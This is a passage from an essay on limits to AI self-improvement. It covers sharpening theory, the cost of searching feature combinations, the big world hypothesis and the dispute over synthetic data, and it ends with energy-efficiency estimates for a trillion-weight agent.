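Huang and colleagues' theory makes two assumptions. The first is that answers the model considers probable tend to be good. If its most probable answer is a popular myth, sharpening will make it repeat the myth more consistently. The second is coverage, meaning that the original model gives the best answers enough probability for sampling to find them. An answer with a probability of one in a million takes about a million samples to find. They proved that, under these assumptions, fine-tuning on the selected answers is essentially the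 best possible method in the worst case. They also proved that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can succeed with less coverage.

Exploration finds the top-scoring answer sooner but doesn't change which answer that is. Once a model gives its top-scoring answer to every question, more sharpening changes nothing, because scoring the answers again with the new model would select the same ones. This limit applies to a model that works on a fixed set of questions without outside help. Yue and colleagues found that training made models more reliable without widening the range of problems they could solve, which fits this account even though their models learned from outside verdicts.

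The theory is less informative about systems whose earlier results change the later questions. A player who has worked out that four stones is a losing position can use this to analyse eight stones, and DreamCoder's routines made longer programs easier to find.

### The price of trying combinations

An agent with all the information it needs still has to find the features that make that information usable. A set of 1,000 features contains 499,500 pairs. If the agent can test 100 pairs at a time and each test takes 10,000 steps, testing them all takes 4,995 rounds, or about 50 million steps. That would take a robot about 58 days at ten steps per second.

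That search is slow but possible, and 10,000 test slots would cut it to half a million steps, or 14 hours. But testing all of the about 166 million sets of three features would take the robot with 100 slots 53 years. There are roughly 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten, far too many for any machine to test one by one.

An agent may not need to search combinations of ten features directly. It can build one in nine stages, joining two features at each stage and keeping the result. If the search at each stage takes 50 million steps, the total is about 450 million. But this works only if each intermediate feature is useful enough to be kept until the next stage. Much of the disagreement about whether search limits self-improvement is about how often intermediate features are that useful.

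Guided proposals can shorten the search further. If the agent pairs only its 50 most useful features, it has 1,225 pairs to try, which takes 13 rounds, or 130,000 steps. That is almost 400 times faster than trying every pair. But the agent will miss pairs whose features are useless on their own, as in the earlier example where reward follows when exactly one of two features is active.

Reserving ten of the 100 slots for random pairs gives the agent some protection. If only one pair in the whole set is useful, the agent could take 500 million steps to find it through those slots. If one pair in 1,000 is useful, it will find one about every million steps. The total number of pairs therefore matters less than the share that are useful, and nobody knows that share for a realistic environment.

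A language model can also guide the search, as in AgentOWL. It might suggest the charger's indicator light immediately, because people have written a lot about indicator lights. It would probably help less with a combination that nobody has described. Selection can narrow the search too. As the models tested by Song and colleagues improved over repeated rounds, they became less likely to produce at least one right answer in many attempts. The researchers suspect that the models failed to recognise rare right answers.

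Search is therefore limited more by difficulty than by a fixed ceiling. The difficulty rises steeply with the size of the combination, but it also depends on the agent's proposals, its hardware and the usefulness of intermediate steps, all of which can improve.

### A world larger than any agent

The third limit, the size of the world, would remain even with unlimited information and search. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton describe it in their 2024 paper, *The Big World Hypothesis*. Amii (2023), summarising an earlier talk by Javed, says that in many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and that the agent couldn't represent the best policy or value function even with infinite data.

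Sutton argued in the Sequoia Capital interview that an agent's world contains many other agents, each as complex as itself. Javed added that the two largest systems in the world could not model each other. This is convincing for complete models, since a full copy of an equally large system would use all of the modeller's capacity. But an agent seldom needs a complete model. Work on value equivalence showed that a model can leave out most of the world and still support good plans. The big world hypothesis is therefore stronger as a claim about perfect behaviour than about behaviour that is good enough.

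It also has clear exceptions, which now include checkers, the game that Samuel's program struggled to master. Behdin and colleagues note that a program from 2007 provably solved checkers, so further learning can't improve the program's win rate.

Older theory often assumed the opposite of a big world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses AIXI, an idealised agent that stands outside its environment, and explains that agents of this type have to be larger than their environments. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) puts the agent inside. Its environment resembles Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid in which each cell turns black or white according to the eight cells around it. Such a grid can carry out any computation, so a finite patch of it can run a learning agent. The patch limits the agent's memory, and there are always sequences of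 behaviour that the agent can't produce.

Lewandowski and colleagues then define a goal for such an agent, which they call interactivity:

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

Here K is the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence. A robot that drives in circles scores close to zero, because a short program describes its movements without any record of the past. A robot that moves at random also scores close to zero, because its past doesn't help predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but follows from experience.

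K is impossible to compute in general, so the researchers use prediction errors instead. They compare the errors of a predictor frozen at the present moment with those of one that keeps learning, and reward the agent for the difference. They prove that an agent pursuing this goal is limited by its capacity and that, if it stops learning, it does worse than it could.

The second result follows from how the score is defined. If the predictor stops learning, it is identical to the frozen one, so the score is zero. The proof therefore shows that agents with this goal must keep learning, but not that all agents must. Lewandowski and colleagues call the link between interactivity and adaptability speculative.

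The experiment tested an agent that observed only its own actions. A deep network of ReLU units couldn't sustain interactivity, but one that computed only weighted sums could, and it did better with more layers. This makes the result harder to use, because a network that computes only weighted sums can't represent even the feature "exactly one of these two is active".

### More to learn, and less room to keep it

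The big world hypothesis supports the hope for endless learning, since an agent in such a world never runs out of things to learn, but the world's size also limits what that learning can achieve. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) describes a small agent that can't store everything in its world, so it has to choose what to take in, keep and discard.

Suppose the robot has room for 1,000 features, and every house requires 100 that are useful nowhere else. It can store the features for ten houses. If it moves between 20 houses, it has to discard the features for one of the first ten to learn the eleventh. After that it can keep learning every day, but it still can't know more than ten houses at once.

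Better features can raise this limit. If 500 features for walls, stairs and chargers serve every house, and each house needs only 25 of its own, the robot can store 20 houses in the same memory. A larger memory would also help. But a memory of n bits has at most 2ⁿ possible states, and one of these is the best on any fixed measure of performance, so an agent of fixed size can't improve forever, even if it never stops learning.

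This limit is mathematically certain, but it may be very far off in practice, since an agent with a billion weights has an enormous number of possible states. The agent starts discarding useful features much earlier, as soon as it has to make room for other useful ones.

### The dispute over synthetic data

Sutton and Javed conclude from the size of the world that AI companies should not use synthetic data to try to go beyond what people have written. Asked about this in the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton called the idea "a big mistake". He argued that a program that generates data is small, so the world it generates is also small and will be wrong in ways that matter. His examples of what it would get wrong were the wear in a robot's motors and the thoughts of the people in the room.

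Javed objected that someone has to decide which synthetic data are good. If a company wants a drone to navigate by echolocation, it must find experts who know what the right data look like. A drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need those experts.

The interviewer objected that the training loss could show which data help, that developers can generate infinitely many synthetic worlds while there is only one real one, and that newer self-driving companies had trained mainly in simulation, with good results.

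Javed replied to the first by asking who would generate the data if all the engineers went on vacation. This is too pessimistic for code, because Absolute Zero generated its own problems, although people had chosen the kinds of problem and built the checking system. His objection is stronger for the drone, because no existing program can check whether an imagined echo is realistic.

On the second objection, he also went too far in saying that even data from 50 different universes wouldn't teach the drone its task unless people had solved it first. AlphaZero learned to play better than the people who wrote its simulator. The data-processing inequality supports a narrower version of his claim. An agent can learn anything that follows from the contents of its simulators, including things their designers never noticed. But if none of the simulators includes motor wear, the agent can't learn from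 them how this drone's motors wear, however many it uses.

Self-driving cars are the hardest case for Sutton and Javed. Javed answered that engineers must have corrected the simulation repeatedly after comparing it with real driving, so the corrections still came from the real world, through people. Behdin and colleagues list differences that simulators tend to miss, such as friction, sensor delays and changes in lighting, and argue that an agent must keep learning after deployment. But they also cite work on transferring robots from simulation to reality that cut the real samples needed for grasping more than 100-fold, from 580,000 to 5,000, though it didn't eliminate the need for them.

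The two sides disagree less than the phrase "a big mistake" suggests. Javed agreed that learning in simulation is valuable and wants agents to build their own simulators, which they could correct whenever a prediction failed. An OaK agent that plans with a learned model is also learning from generated experience. The two sides still disagree about whether people or the agent should build and correct the simulator. People can do it well where the rules are known, as in games and mathematics, or where the market will pay for a large team of engineers. Javed's argument is strongest for the many tasks that meet neither condition.

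A single robot can observe only one part of the world at a time, and only in real time, a limit on real experience that the interview didn't address. Simulation can compress years of driving into days, so a robot may learn more about rare events such as accidents from an imperfect simulator than from a lifetime of accurate experience.

### A trillion weights on 20 watts

The size of the world also explains why Oak Lab cares so much about efficiency, since an agent that can never hold everything benefits from every extra weight it can run. In the same interview, Javed admitted that the lab's target of a trillion weights on 20 watts is impossible with current technology, because keeping that many weights in memory would probably take more than 20 watts alone.

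If the agent used every weight once per second, it would have only 20 trillionths of a joule to read, apply and update each one, with nothing left for storage. Using 1% of the weights each second would allow 100 times as much energy for each weight used, but it wouldn't solve the storage problem that Javed described.

Javed and Sutton expect better hardware to close the gap in five to ten years. Sutton reasoned that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it improves about 100-fold in ten years, so a system that needs 2,000 watts today would need 20 by then. Javed thinks the right algorithms could already run on less than 2,000 watts, but he gave no measurements. The estimate depends heavily on the deadline and the doubling rate. At Sutton's rate, efficiency improves only about tenfold in five years, so a system would have to run on 200 watts today to reach 20 by then. If efficiency doubles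 every three years instead, it improves only about tenfold even in ten years.
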